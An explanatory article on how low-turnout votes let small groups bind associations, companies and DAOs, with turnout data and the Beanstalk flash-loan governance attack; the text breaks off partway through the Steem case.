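# Could AI agents capture organizations through low-participation votes?

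## How can a few votes bind a whole organization?

Clubs, charities, companies and online collectives settle many of their most important questions by vote, and the result normally binds every member, including those who took no part. The rules usually require a majority of the votes cast, rather than of all members, and a minimum turnout that can be a small fraction of the membership, so a few voters can decide for everyone. An unattended vote is a valid vote in which most eligible voters neither vote nor keep track of what has been proposed.

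Winning a low-participation vote confers formal authority, which is power that an organization's own rules recognize, for example through a passed resolution, a board seat or control of the funds. People have taken over organizations this way, and AI agents might be able to as well. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through accounts, software or money. How easily either could do so depends on the steps between a proposal and its effects, which differ considerably between a members' association, a company and an organization run on a blockchain.

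### In a members' association

Each member of an association normally has one vote, regardless of how much they have paid in. Before a vote, someone with the power to call a meeting gives the members notice of when and where it will happen and what it will decide. For charities in England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Charity meetings* (2024) recommends at least three weeks' notice if a charity's own rules do not set a period. A charity that is also a company must give at least fourteen days. Members of a charitable company can also force a meeting. If 5% of the voting members ask for one, the trustees, who run the charity, have 21 days to call it. If the trustees fail to do so, the members can call it themselves.

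The association next checks who is eligible to vote. Its register shows who is a member, and its rules show whether an absent member may vote by proxy, meaning through a person or an instruction authorized to cast that member's vote. Many American societies follow Robert's Rules of Order, a manual whose default rules give way to the law and to a society's own bylaws. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Robert's Rules of Order, ordinary assemblies do not permit proxies unless the law or the bylaws provide for them.

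The meeting then needs a quorum, the minimum participation that makes a decision valid. According to Purdue Extension's *Robert's Rules of Order Cheat Sheet*, the quorum is meant to stop "an unrepresentative group" from acting in the name of the whole organization. How well it does that depends on how high it is set. Section 5512 of the California Corporations Code sets a default of one-third of the voting power for nonprofit corporations, though a bylaw may set a different figure. For cooperatives, section 12462 sets a default of 250 members or 5% of the voting power, whichever is less, so a cooperative with 100,000 members can hold a valid meeting with 250 of them. In *Charity meetings: making decisions and voting*, 2013 guidance that it has since withdrawn, the Charity Commission warned that absences can make valid meetings difficult if the quorum is too high, and that a small minority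 may impose its views if it is too low.

A majority means more than half of the votes cast, so 9 votes out of 17 carry a motion, and abstentions have no effect. Someone then has to carry out the decision, such as a treasurer who makes the payment or a solicitor who transfers the building, and that person may notice that something is wrong and ask for advice before acting. Some votes are not binding, and the Charity Commission tells the chair of an annual meeting to make clear which votes, if any, bind the trustees.

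### In a company

Company votes usually attach to shares, not people, so someone with 10,000 shares outvotes 9,999 others who hold one each. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, each share carries one vote unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and shareholders must receive notice between 10 and 60 days before a meeting (Delaware Code, *Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it).

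Because shares change hands constantly, the company needs a record date, when it counts holdings to determine who may vote and how many votes each holder has. The board may set that date between 10 and 60 days before the meeting. Someone who buys shares the day after the record date can't vote them at that meeting, but the seller still can.

Few shareholders need to attend a meeting, since shares represented by proxy count as present. A shareholder can authorize a proxy electronically if the transmission includes information showing that it came from the shareholder. The authority lapses after three years unless the proxy provides for a longer period. The default quorum is a majority of the shares entitled to vote, which a company can lower to no less than one-third. An ordinary resolution then needs a majority of the shares present, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The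 smallest bloc that can carry a resolution is therefore just over a quarter of all voting shares under the default rules, and just over a sixth at the lowest permitted quorum. Electing a director can take far fewer votes, because the default requirement is a plurality, meaning more votes than any rival. If nobody else is standing, a single share voted in favor is enough once there is a quorum.

The default quorum is even lower in the United Kingdom. For any company with more than one member, the Companies Act 2006 (*Quorum at meetings*) requires only two qualifying persons to be present, unless the company's articles provide otherwise. A qualifying person can be a member, a member's proxy or the representative of a corporate member.

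Large Delaware companies must appoint inspectors, who check the proxies and ballots and certify the count. Directors and officers then carry out the decision, and a shareholder who thinks the vote was invalid can ask the state's Court of Chancery to determine the result.

### In a DAO

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a body whose members govern shared software or funds through votes recorded on or tied to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Votes come from governance tokens, which are tradable digital assets. Among other things, the votes control the treasury, which holds the organization's funds. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), cites an estimate that all DAO treasuries together hold more than $30 billion.

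A practical reason for counting tokens instead of people is that a blockchain shows addresses, not identities. One person can create as many addresses as they like, so one vote per address would reward whoever created the most. But counting tokens means that anyone who can buy them on the market can buy votes, without applying for membership and usually without giving a name.

Many token holders don't vote themselves but assign their votes to a delegate, who casts those votes for them. In some DAOs, tokens carry no votes until the holder names a delegate, which can be the holder's own address. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) explains that delegates differ from elected representatives, who serve for a set term with one vote each, because holders can take their votes back from a delegate.

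A proposal follows the company pattern fairly closely until the end. A holder or delegate with enough voting power submits it. Members may have argued about it on a forum or taken an informal poll, but Feichtinger and colleagues note that these steps are often only conventions, which a proposer can skip. After a delay that serves as the notice period, the software records everyone's balance in a snapshot, which is equivalent to a company's record date. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that 11 had voting delays of between one and seven days, while 8 had none. Voting then runs for a set period, and in most DAOs the proposal passes if it reaches a quorum and a majority. Two of the 48 also used a procedure in which a proposal takes effect unless enough votes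 oppose it, though only a few trusted parties may start it.

DAOs differ from companies most in how they carry out decisions. Half of the 48 DAOs voted on the blockchain itself, where a program can carry out a proposal once it has passed. In nearly all of these DAOs, anyone can start that program. If the proposal satisfied the voting rules, the program moves the money or changes the software, whatever the proposal's purpose. The other half voted on an outside platform and needed a group of trusted signers to carry out the result. These signers can block any proposal, harmful or good, by doing nothing.

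DAOs that carry out vote results automatically often add a timelock, a required delay between a decision and its execution. In the study, nine DAOs had no timelock, and the others had one lasting one to three days. Some DAOs also have a veto holder, a person or group who can cancel a proposal before it takes effect.

### The arithmetic of a small meeting

Imagine a society with 1,000 members, one vote each, and a quorum of 100. Its committee gives proper notice of a motion to sell the society's hall. Exactly 100 members come and all of them vote. The motion passes by 51 to 49, so 5.1% of the members have committed the society to selling the hall.

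Abstentions can lower the number further. If 60 of those present abstain, 21 of the remaining 40 votes decide, unless the society's rules require a majority of everyone present, which is still 51. But the 51 supporters cannot do this by themselves. They need 49 more people in the room to make a quorum, and here those people were their opponents. If one opponent had stayed home, the meeting could not have sold anything.

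If the quorum were raised to 300, a meeting of 100 people could not approve the sale. If exactly 300 people came and all voted, approval would take 151 votes, so the original 51 supporters would need another 100. But a society that can rarely gather 300 people would also struggle to do routine business, such as electing a treasurer.

Suppose instead that the quorum stays at 100 and some of the 900 absent members return. If just two return and both vote against the sale, it fails, because a 51 to 51 tie is not a majority. A larger turnout changes the result only if the absent members think differently from those who came. If 200 return and split evenly, the sale still passes, by 151 to 149. If they split three to one against it, it fails by 199 to 101.

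A rule could also require a second vote a month later. If the same 100 people come back and vote the same way, the result doesn't change. But the month gives the others time to find out what happened. If 100 of them also attend and 60 vote against, the sale fails by 109 to 91.

Some laws more directly restrict what a poorly attended meeting can decide. Under section 5512 of the California Corporations Code, if the bylaws allow a quorum below one-third and fewer than one-third take part in a regular meeting, members may vote only on matters whose general nature the notice announced. The 51 could vote to sell the hall, since the notice mentioned it, but could not add a motion from the floor to divide the proceeds among themselves. A walkout would not reduce the number of votes they need. If members leave after a meeting has opened with a quorum, the rest may continue, but any decision needs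 at least a majority of the required quorum, which is still 51 votes. Robert's Rules of Order is stricter and lets any member halt business by pointing out that the meeting no longer has a quorum.

If votes are counted by 1,000 tokens instead of 1,000 members, a holder of 100 tokens can meet the quorum alone, and wins unless holders of at least 100 other tokens vote against. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) found that the largest delegate alone could meet the quorum in about two-thirds of the DAOs whose quorum they could observe. They add that this does not imply coordination or capture.

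### What counts as capture

Capture means gaining control of an organization's decisions or assets against the interests of most of its members, so a small vote alone doesn't amount to capture. If the 51 sell the hall because the roof is failing and spend the money on a better hall, a minority has made the decision, but not against the interests of the other members. Many organizations run this way for decades, with members who are content to leave the work to those who care about it.

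Activism also differs from capture, even when it removes the existing leadership. A shareholder with a small stake may campaign openly for new directors and win because other owners agree, and all the owners gain if the share price rises. Management's dislike of the campaign doesn't show whether it serves the members' interests.

The definition's weak point is that somebody has to judge the interests of absent members, who have left no record of what they want. This is easy when a proposal would send the whole treasury to its author, because it is hard to imagine informed members agreeing to that. A vote to merge with a rival or change a society's purpose is much harder to classify, because members could reasonably disagree about it even with full attendance. It helps to ask whether the proposal moves common property to the people who voted for it and whether the others object once they learn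 of it, though neither test will settle every case.

Fraud can also capture an organization, but it does so by deceiving voters or falsifying votes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes one form, in which a DAO proposal does something other than what voters would reasonably infer from its description, even though the software has no fault and the proposal satisfies every voting rule. Capture through a low-participation vote doesn't need deception, because it can succeed even with a completely accurate notice if hardly anyone reads it.

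Software bugs are a separate problem, at least in principle. In 2016 a thief took about $50 million from an early organization called The DAO by exploiting a flaw in its code, not by winning a vote. Feichtinger and colleagues' survey separates attacks on code from those that rely on controlling tokens, on bribery or on human inattention and error. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a DAO's code also sets its rules. Pahari and colleagues reviewed the survey's 28 incidents and classed 16 as governance attacks, meaning that a different governance mechanism would have prevented them. Ten of these involved acquiring tokens, and the other six resulted from bugs in the governance software itself, which let an attacker violate the organization's intended rules while following the rules as coded.

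### Valid, lawful and fair

Following the procedure shows that an organization has made a decision, but courts have long treated whether that decision was lawful or fair as a separate question. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries*, a 1971 case available on Justia, the directors of a Delaware company moved its annual meeting to an earlier date while some shareholders were preparing to contest their reelection. Management argued that it had complied strictly with the statute. The court answered that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible." Delaware judges therefore test directors' actions twice, first for legal authorization and then for equity, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *An Entirely Fair Transaction Might Still Be Inequitable or Unjustified* (2021).

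That doctrine restrains directors, who owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Ordinary members have much more freedom to vote in their own interest, so a court may find it harder to undo a selfish vote by 51 members than a selfish decision by a board. Courts also take time. A company's officers can wait for a ruling before acting, but a self-executing vote may empty the treasury before anyone files a complaint, and an order to return the money is of little use if nobody knows who took it.

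Some DAOs therefore let a veto holder inside the organization make that judgment. At Venus, a proposal to hand over control of the treasury won a majority of the votes cast, but the veto holder canceled it. The treasury stayed intact, though Pahari and colleagues point out that the veto overrode the majority of votes. Calling the veto a rescue means deciding that those votes did not reflect what the members wanted.

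## How few people vote, and why?

Turnout figures for the same organization can differ widely depending on what the votes are a percentage of. For Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service, *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) reports that voters cast an average of 33% of delegated tokens in votes up to November 2022. Dotan, Yaish and colleagues (2023), in *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi*, found a turnout of 11% of all tokens in circulation. In early 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues measured turnout at 5% of all tokens in existence. Turnout may have fallen in the meantime, but most of the gap probably comes from dividing by different totals.

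### Turnout in DAOs

Feichtinger and colleagues examined 26 DAOs of all sizes as of 31 March 2024, averaging turnout over the last five completed votes in each. On average, voters cast about 5% of all tokens. The median was about 3%, and one DAO with 47% turnout raised the average. In the 20 DAOs that require delegation, voters cast about 34% of the delegated tokens, ranging from about 1% to 81% across DAOs.

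The two averages are compatible because holders leave most tokens undelegated. In Compound, holders had delegated only about 23% of all tokens, and voters cast 22% of those, so the votes came to 5% of the total.

The newest figures come from Madhwal and colleagues, who collected their data on 5 October 2026 and could calculate turnout for 50 DAOs. For each DAO, they averaged the number of tokens cast in up to 20 recent votes and divided it by the total token supply. Median turnout was 4.3% and mean turnout was 9.4%. The mean is higher than in 2024, but the two studies cover different DAOs and different numbers of votes, so comparing them can't establish a trend. Both studies imply that about 95% of the tokens in a typical DAO are not used in a vote.

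Turnout looks even lower when measured by voters instead of tokens. Half of Compound's 133 proposals up to November 2022 drew 38 voters or fewer, while about 210,000 addresses held its token. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people, since an exchange can keep thousands of customers' tokens at one address.

### Turnout in companies

Listed companies have much higher turnout, mainly because of their large investors. In the 2025 season of American annual meetings, individual investors voted 28% of their shares and institutions voted 76.6% of theirs, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*. The data, which also appear in Broadridge's *ProxyPulse*, cover shares held through more than 1,000 brokers and custodian banks. Individual turnout was the lowest in nine years, and institutional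 turnout was the lowest in at least ten. Smaller institutions accounted for most of the decline, particularly at companies with a low market value.

In the previous year, individuals owned 31.7% of shares and voted 29.8% of those, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 proxy season review* (2024), so they left about 22% of all shares unvoted. Those votes could easily decide a close contest, but anyone trying to win control with a small stake would still face institutions that own most of the company and usually vote.

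Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* gives an average quorum of 84%. This is presumably the proportion of voting shares present or represented at a meeting, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages of shares that each group of investors voted.

### Turnout where each person has one vote

Attendance at clubs and cooperatives is harder to measure because the figures tend to be in the minutes of individual meetings. California's low default quorum for cooperatives suggests that lawmakers expected few members to attend, but it doesn't show how many actually do.

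Swiss referendums offer a rough substitute, since each voter has one vote and the questions come up several times a year. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) cites research that puts average turnout at 45% in any single referendum, while 80 to 90% of the population take part in at least one over four years. A national electorate receives far more publicity and reminders than the members of a housing cooperative, so the 45% figure can't be used to estimate attendance at a cooperative's annual meeting. The more useful finding is that people who miss one vote often take part in others, and may be choosing which ones.

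The same doesn't seem to be true of DAOs. In Compound's first two and a half years, roughly, only 3,335 addresses voted, and about half of those voted just once. Some of the other holders had delegated their tokens, which gave them a kind of representation, but the contrast with Switzerland is very large.

### Who holds the votes that remain

Low turnout matters more in DAOs because the remaining votes are spread unevenly. Madhwal and colleagues had delegate data for 52 DAOs. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 41.6% of the delegated voting power, the top five held 88.7% and the top ten held 97.8%. Typically, the two largest delegates together held more than half. These percentages cover only delegated tokens. The real concentration could be higher, because one person may control several of the addresses.

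The people who build a DAO often also hold many of its votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs. In 7.5% of them, contributors such as project owners, administrators and developers had, on average, enough voting power to decide the outcome alone.

Low turnout gives large token holders more power. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which only half of all tokens vote and the smaller holders favor a proposal by two to one. Large holders can then defeat it with 12.6% of all tokens. If 50 out of 100 tokens vote, the large holders cast 12.6 against, and the other 37.4 split into about 24.9 in favor and 12.5 against, so the proposal loses by 25.1 to 24.9. If all 100 tokens voted and the smaller holders split the same way, the large holders would need just over 25, about twice as many.

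### Why people stay away

The standard explanation is rational apathy, the idea that not voting can be sensible for each individual even if it is bad for the group. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument about elections in the 1950s. Voting is worthwhile only if the voter's potential gain, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the result, outweighs the time and effort of learning about the question and voting. Suppose a bad decision would cost a club member $200 and the member has a 1 in 100 chance of casting the deciding vote. The expected benefit of voting is $2, which hardly justifies spending an evening reading the accounts.

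Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to large groups in the 1960s. If other members defeat a bad proposal, those who did not vote benefit just as much, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. In companies, the result is the separation of ownership and control that Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had described in 1932. Thousands of small owners each have too little at stake to supervise the managers, who run the company largely as they see fit.

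Where votes are tied to tokens or shares, large holders have more reason to vote than small ones. They have more to lose from a bad decision and a better chance of changing it, but reading a proposal takes them no longer than it takes anyone else.

On a blockchain, small and large token holders also pay the same fee to vote. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* found that casting a vote in Compound cost $7.88 on average up to November 2022, with a median of $1.48 and a maximum of $294. At the median fee, someone with 10 tokens paid about 15 cents per token, while someone with 100,000 paid a tiny fraction of a cent. The fee depends on how busy the network is. Dotan and colleagues found that in all three DAOs they checked, people cast fewer votes when the fee was high.

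Removing the fee does bring in more people. Pahari and colleagues studied a large DAO that holds a free, non-binding poll before each binding vote. The free polls drew more voters but far fewer tokens in total, possibly because large holders waited for the binding vote. Convenience may not be enough either, since *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* cites research that found no evidence that digital voting raises turnout in public elections.

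### Where the explanation falls short

Some people vote even when a cost-benefit calculation would favor abstaining. Of the 9,500 votes cast in Compound up to November 2022, 1,732 carried no voting power because the voters had no delegated tokens. Half of all votes carried a tenth of a token or less. These voters paid a fee even though their votes made no difference to the result. Some may not have realized this, but others probably wanted to show their support, which is also a common reason for voting in ordinary elections.

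Many token holders don't vote for reasons unrelated to the proposal. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* looked at 48 large DAOs in September 2025, of which 36 required holders to register before voting. On average, holders had registered only 21% of outstanding tokens, which exclude the treasury's own tokens and those still awaiting release to staff or investors. More than 10% of outstanding tokens were on centralized exchanges, which generally don't vote on their customers' behalf. Others were in trading or lending programs that often have no way to register, so their owners had to choose between earning a return and voting. Fifteen of the DAOs also required voters to lock up their tokens, which prevented them from selling for a period. An investor who bought tokens for the return may be unwilling to do that even if they care about the DAO.

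Other members don't vote because they agree with what is happening. Dotan and colleagues found that 76% of Aave's proposals and 62% of Compound's passed with more than 99% of the votes cast. In most DAOs anyone can watch the running total, so a holder who sees a sensible proposal winning easily has no reason to pay to vote for it. But near-unanimous results don't prove that nonvoters agree, since the results would look the same if opponents had given up or had never heard of the proposal.

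A better test is whether absent voters return when something is wrong, and sometimes they do. In November 2023 a buyer of governance tokens tried to pass a proposal to take over Indexed Finance, a DAO for managing investment portfolios. One of its founders publicly asked token holders to vote against it, and enough did to defeat it narrowly. But when someone else tried again six days later with more tokens, the opponents could not match that number.

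People can also tire of opposing a proposal that keeps returning. In 2024, Compound's members voted on three successive versions of a disputed proposal. Each drew fewer opposing votes than the one before, and the third passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Pahari and colleagues suggest that voters had seen the first two fail and expected the third to fail as well. So an organization can't rely on absent members to block a proposal, because they have to hear about it in time, believe that it could pass and hold enough votes to stop it.

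### Delegation as a remedy

If reading every proposal isn't worth an ordinary member's time, members can appoint someone to read on behalf of many of them. DAO members do this through delegation. A holder chooses a delegate once and can then ignore individual proposals, while the delegate holds enough votes to make the reading worthwhile. The software identifies a delegate only by an address, so the delegate could be a person, a company or an AI agent.

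*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* found that delegation raises participation but often concentrates power. In 20% of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes exceeded that of the ten largest direct voters by more than five percentage points. In about 40% of the DAOs with delegation, the difference was negligible, often because token holders hardly used delegation. Part of the concentration comes from how people choose delegates. Popular delegation websites list delegates by voting power, so the largest appear first and attract still more votes (*Fairness in Token Delegation*, 2025).

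Delegates may not vote either. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues examined, the number of addresses voting on a recent proposal equaled 3.2% of the number of registered delegates. Many delegates hold very few votes, so this figure is a poor guide to the share of voting power used. But a token holder who has delegated to an inactive address is no better represented than one who never delegated.

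Fund investors can now similarly choose a policy that determines how the fund votes their portion of its shares at company meetings. Vanguard (2026) reported that more than half a million investors in its eligible funds had done so, a more than sixfold increase. This way their preferences count, but they may know nothing about any particular resolution.

### Low turnout and low attention

Turnout is an imperfect measure of how well members guard an organization. A DAO where only 4% of tokens vote may have several professional delegates who read every proposal closely and would warn the others about a bad one. In a DAO with high turnout, many voters may approve proposals without reading them.

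Even people who vote may not check that their votes were recorded correctly. Between April and August 2021, a fault in Tally, a widely used voting website, recorded votes against proposals on the blockchain as votes in favor. Nobody noticed for more than three months, although the record was public. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the fault changed any result.

### Dormant organizations that still hold money

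Members are least attentive in a dormant organization, where they have stopped making decisions but the rules still apply. A club can go dormant with money left in its bank account, though a bank or treasurer would normally have to approve a payment. In a DAO, a valid vote may be enough to move the funds.

Many DAOs are dormant. Only 25 of the 54 in Madhwal and colleagues' sample had completed a vote on any proposal in the 12 months before October 2026, so turnout figures for the other 29 describe votes that were at least a year old. The researchers began with 7,864 organizations listed on Tally, of which only 3,234 had ever recorded a proposal. Many of the rest may be tests or abandoned experiments, though some could still hold money. In 11 of the 54, the quorum was higher than all the voting power that holders had delegated, so no proposal could pass unless more holders delegated.

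An organization is in danger when it still holds money and its voting rules still work, but nobody is watching. Synthetify's DAO had been inactive since December 2022 but still controlled assets in October 2023, when a buyer of its tokens passed a proposal to take those assets. Nobody voted against it. Indexed Finance had also declined, after a hack in 2021, and still held valuable tokens, but its founder was paying attention and reached enough holders to defeat the first attempt to take them. Feichtinger and colleagues note that DAOs mostly rely on social media and chat groups to warn their members, and these work worst once a project is inactive and its members have stopped reading them.

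## What did the Beanstalk attack show about borrowed votes?

Beanstalk was an active project when an attacker won control of it on 17 April 2022. It issued a stablecoin called the bean, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. About 50 people contributed to the project, and its members had already changed its software by vote at least a dozen times. The attacker nevertheless used a loan to acquire a two-thirds majority, voted to take the project's funds and repaid the loan, all in under 13 seconds, according to The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million*.

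### How someone can borrow a majority for a few seconds

A flash loan requires no collateral because the borrower takes it and repays it within a single blockchain transaction, which can include many other steps. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the repayment fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, so the lender still has the money. Lenders can therefore offer very large sums to strangers. Traders use these loans legitimately, for example to profit from price differences between exchanges or to refinance other debts.

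Flash loans become dangerous when an organization measures voting power at the moment of the vote. Someone who holds tokens for one transaction then has as many votes per token as someone who has held them for years. If a bad decision drives the price down, the long-term holder loses money, but the borrower has already returned the tokens. This is an extreme form of empty voting, which means voting with shares or tokens without bearing the matching economic risk. Investors can do something similar with borrowed company shares.

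Jon Stephens, who runs the security firm Veridise, argues that the loan made the Beanstalk attack "cheap, not possible" (Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*). Anyone rich enough could have reached the same majority with their own money. But very few people have a billion dollars available, so the loan greatly increased the number of possible attackers.

### What happened at Beanstalk

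Beanstalk members who deposited approved assets received voting units called Stalk. Voting ordinarily closed before a proposal took effect, so a last-minute deposit did not count. But under an emergency rule, a proposal at least 24 hours old could take effect immediately if its supporters had two-thirds of all Stalk, and the software calculated that share from the deposits present at that moment.

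At a town hall on the day of the attack, Beanstalk's founders explained why they had given voters so much power over the software. The original design hadn't worked, and nobody knew in advance what changes it would need.

The day before the attack, someone had submitted two proposals that looked like a donation of $250,000 to Ukraine. Until then, the development team had known about every proposal before it appeared. The founders found these two odd but didn't see them as a threat. Once the 24 hours had passed, the attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to obtain enough Stalk for the emergency rule. The founders put the attacker's share at 67%, while Stephens puts it at roughly 79%. Either share was enough to pass the proposal, which moved the project's assets to the attacker.

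The founders then used their privileges as the software's owners to pause Beanstalk and remove its voting system. They reported the theft to the FBI and revealed their previously secret names to make clear that they had not been involved. They had no doubt that the attack was a crime, although the software had followed its rules exactly.

### Would more voters have stopped it?

Full turnout would not have stopped the Beanstalk attack. The emergency rule required two-thirds of all Stalk, not two-thirds of the votes cast, and the attacker's deposit created new Stalk. Suppose the existing members had 100 votes. A newcomer whose deposit added 200 would hold two-thirds of the new total of 300 and would win even if every existing member voted against. A higher quorum would not have helped much either, since the attacker alone could have met any quorum up to two-thirds.

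The Beanstalk attack showed that someone with no lasting stake in an organization can take its funds through a validly counted vote. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of absent voters, because the main failure was a rule that counted deposits as they stood at the moment of the vote.

Inattention did matter in another way, because the proposals were public for a day and the founders could have paused the software during that time, as they did afterward. One person who understood the danger and could reach the founders might have done more to prevent the attack than thousands of extra votes. Stephens believes an automated check during those 24 hours would have flagged the attack and possibly stopped it, though his firm sells a tool for such checks.

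Members had raised the risk before the attack. According to The Verge, one wrote in February 2022 that the rules did not appear to account for flash-loan attacks on voting. The founders' account replied that such manipulation was not a concern until Stalk was "liquid," meaning easy to trade. But people could get Stalk by making a deposit, without buying it from another member. Five days before the attack, someone asked about flash loans again, and the founders addressed only price manipulation.

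### Why there are two figures for the loss

News reports usually say Beanstalk lost $182 million. Feichtinger and colleagues give the same figure for the damage but put the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Two days after the attack, the development team, Beanstalk Farms, said in *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) that the attacker had stolen about $77 million in "non-Beanstalk user assets."

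According to the founders, the larger figure included beans at their price before the attack, while the smaller one counted only other assets, mostly ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The numbers fit this fairly well, since the gap is about $105 million and the founders estimated that some 108 million beans, each worth about a dollar, had existed before the attack. The attacker could not have sold them all at that price. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the bean fell by 90% immediately after the attack, which would have reduced the value of $105 million in beans to around $10 million.

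Stephens instead attributes the gap to loan repayments, trading fees and the poor prices the attacker got when selling. Fees and poor prices may explain part of it, but repaying a loan returns the lender's money and costs Beanstalk nothing. The smaller figure better measures what the attacker gained. Members lost more than the attacker gained, because the beans they still owned had become almost worthless.

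### The dispute over the audit

The security firm Omniscia completed an audit of Beanstalk's software 15 days before the attack. It reported 76 findings, was satisfied that the team had addressed them all, and concluded that "no outstanding issues remain within the codebase" (Omniscia (2022)). The attacker's proposal was the eighteenth of Beanstalk's numbered improvement proposals (BIP-18), but the audit covered the software only as far as BIP-7, as Beanstalk Farms' *Omniscia Audit of Beanstalk Completed* (2022) stated at the time.

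After the attack, Omniscia said it had finished its audit before the flash-loan weakness entered the software, according to The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack*. The founders disagreed, saying the emergency rule had existed since Beanstalk's launch and was in the code Omniscia reviewed. They acknowledged that the attack also involved deposit types that members approved later, but did not consider those the flaw.

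So the two sides mostly disagreed about which part to call the weakness. Stephens's analysis supports the founders on this point, since he traces the failure to the emergency rule's use of current deposits. It doesn't show whether anyone could have raised enough votes under the version Omniscia audited, which had fewer types of deposit.

Auditors may also have been looking mainly for faults in code. Feichtinger and colleagues found that almost all the critical weaknesses reported in audits were of this kind, while real attacks often relied on acquiring votes or exploiting human behavior. Beanstalk's emergency rule worked as written and intended, but the mistake was to assume that whoever had two-thirds of the votes would also have a lasting interest in the project.

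### The relaunch

Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* that Beanstalk offered the attacker a reward for returning 90% of the money. Beanstalk also tried to raise $77 million from private investors but collected only $10 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Beanstalk Farms comes back for round two after $182 million exploit*.

Members meanwhile agreed to pay another firm, Halborn, $200,000 in digital dollars for a complete audit (Beanstalk Farms' *BFP-66*). A further review, Trail of Bits' *Beanstalk* (2022), identified 13 issues, three of high severity. Beanstalk restarted on 6 August 2022, exactly a year after its first launch, after a vote with more than 99% support.

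After the attack, the project moved control to a wallet that several community members operated jointly until it could build a secure voting system, as The Block's *Beanstalk stablecoin relaunches four months after $182 million exploit* reported. In the meantime, votes did not execute automatically, so a borrowed majority could not move the money by itself, but members had to trust the people who controlled the wallet.

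### How an earlier count defeats flash loans

Flash loans add no votes if the snapshot is taken before voting opens. Blockchains process transactions in batches called blocks, and a snapshot can record balances at the end of a block. Suppose it does so at noon on Monday. A flash loan taken out on Tuesday is too late to count. One taken out just before noon on Monday doesn't count either, because the borrower must return the tokens within the same transaction, before the block ends.

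Stephens warns that each vote must rely on a single snapshot, or the same tokens could count twice. Feichtinger and colleagues note that a delay of just one block between a proposal and its vote is enough to stop flash-loan attacks. But such a short delay gives other holders almost no time to learn of the proposal and delegate their tokens, so a DAO that is safe from flash loans can still be vulnerable to a surprise proposal.

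Snapshots do not stop purchases or longer loans. A borrower can put up collateral, pay interest and keep the tokens until after the count. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that this borrower still avoids the risk of a fall in the token's price, because returning the same number of tokens releases the collateral whatever the tokens are then worth. A buyer bears that risk while holding the tokens.

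One response is to make voters lock up their tokens, as 15 of the 48 DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* did. Six made voters wait to get their tokens back, and the tokens carried no votes during the wait. The other nine let voters choose how long to lock their tokens and reduced their voting power as the end of the lock approached.

Lock-ups make borrowing less attractive, but they also discourage honest voters. Members of MakerDAO, which runs a lending service and issues its own stablecoin, discussed this problem in *[Urgent] Flash Loans and securing the Maker Protocol*, a forum thread from 2020. They expected a one-block lock to stop flash loans but could not say how long a lock must be to deter ordinary borrowers. Wango and colleagues add that rewarding people for holding tokens longer can give established holders too much influence,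 even after their interests have diverged from the DAO's.

### MakerDAO, 2020

MakerDAO's members were having that discussion because a software team called B.Protocol had just used a flash loan to pass a vote there, 18 months before the attack on Beanstalk. B.Protocol wanted access to MakerDAO's price data. Its request had already gone through preliminary polls and was part of a binding proposal on 23 October (MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020)). Three days later, B.Protocol borrowed $7 million of MKR, MakerDAO's governance token, used it to pass the proposal, and returned it.

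The borrowed votes succeeded, but this was not capture in any ordinary sense. The request was public and fairly minor, and The Block's *MakerDAO issues warning after a flash loan is used* reported no sign of malice. B.Protocol's founder wrote in the forum thread that the team had wanted to start a technical discussion about the weakness and regretted not disclosing it more responsibly.

MakerDAO responded to the attack within days by proposing to lengthen the delay before decisions took effect from 12 hours to 72 (MakerDAO). Members approved the plan, which also disabled two emergency powers that a flash-loan borrower might have abused. Without those powers, MakerDAO would be slower to respond to a real emergency.

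The risk of takeovers funded by flash loans was publicly known before Beanstalk launched in August 2021. Researchers had warned MakerDAO about it in February 2020, according to Feichtinger and colleagues, and MakerDAO had discussed it publicly ten months before the launch. Stephens nevertheless writes that such takeovers were "still a new and largely undocumented pattern" when Beanstalk launched, and perhaps no one had yet stolen a treasury that way.

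### Steem, 2020

The dispute over Steem, a blockchain built around social media, involved tokens that exchanges held, not flash loans. Token holders elected the operators who ran the network. In early 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought the company behind Steem and, with it, a large number of tokens. The operators feared that he would have too much power, so they changed the software so that those tokens couldn't be used to vote.

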